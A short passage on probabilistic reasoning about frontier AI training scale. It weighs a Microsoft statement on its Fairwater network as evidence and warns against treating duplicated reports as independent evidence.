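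In November 2025, Microsoft wrote in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the network linking its Fairwater sites was designed to support training models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing power, so it may know something about plans for future models. But it gave no date for training a model of that size, and Cerebras and Graphcore made similar claims in 2021 and 2022 that no finished model followed. If Microsoft's statement is 1.5 times as likely when a customer is training such a model as when none is, it raises a 1% probability of such training to about 1.5%.

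The easiest mistake to make here is to count copies of the same post as independent evidence. If ten websites repeat the anonymous post and a reader multiplies the odds by 2.5 for each of them, the probability rises from 1% to 99%. If all ten got the story from the same account, it should rise only to 2.5%.
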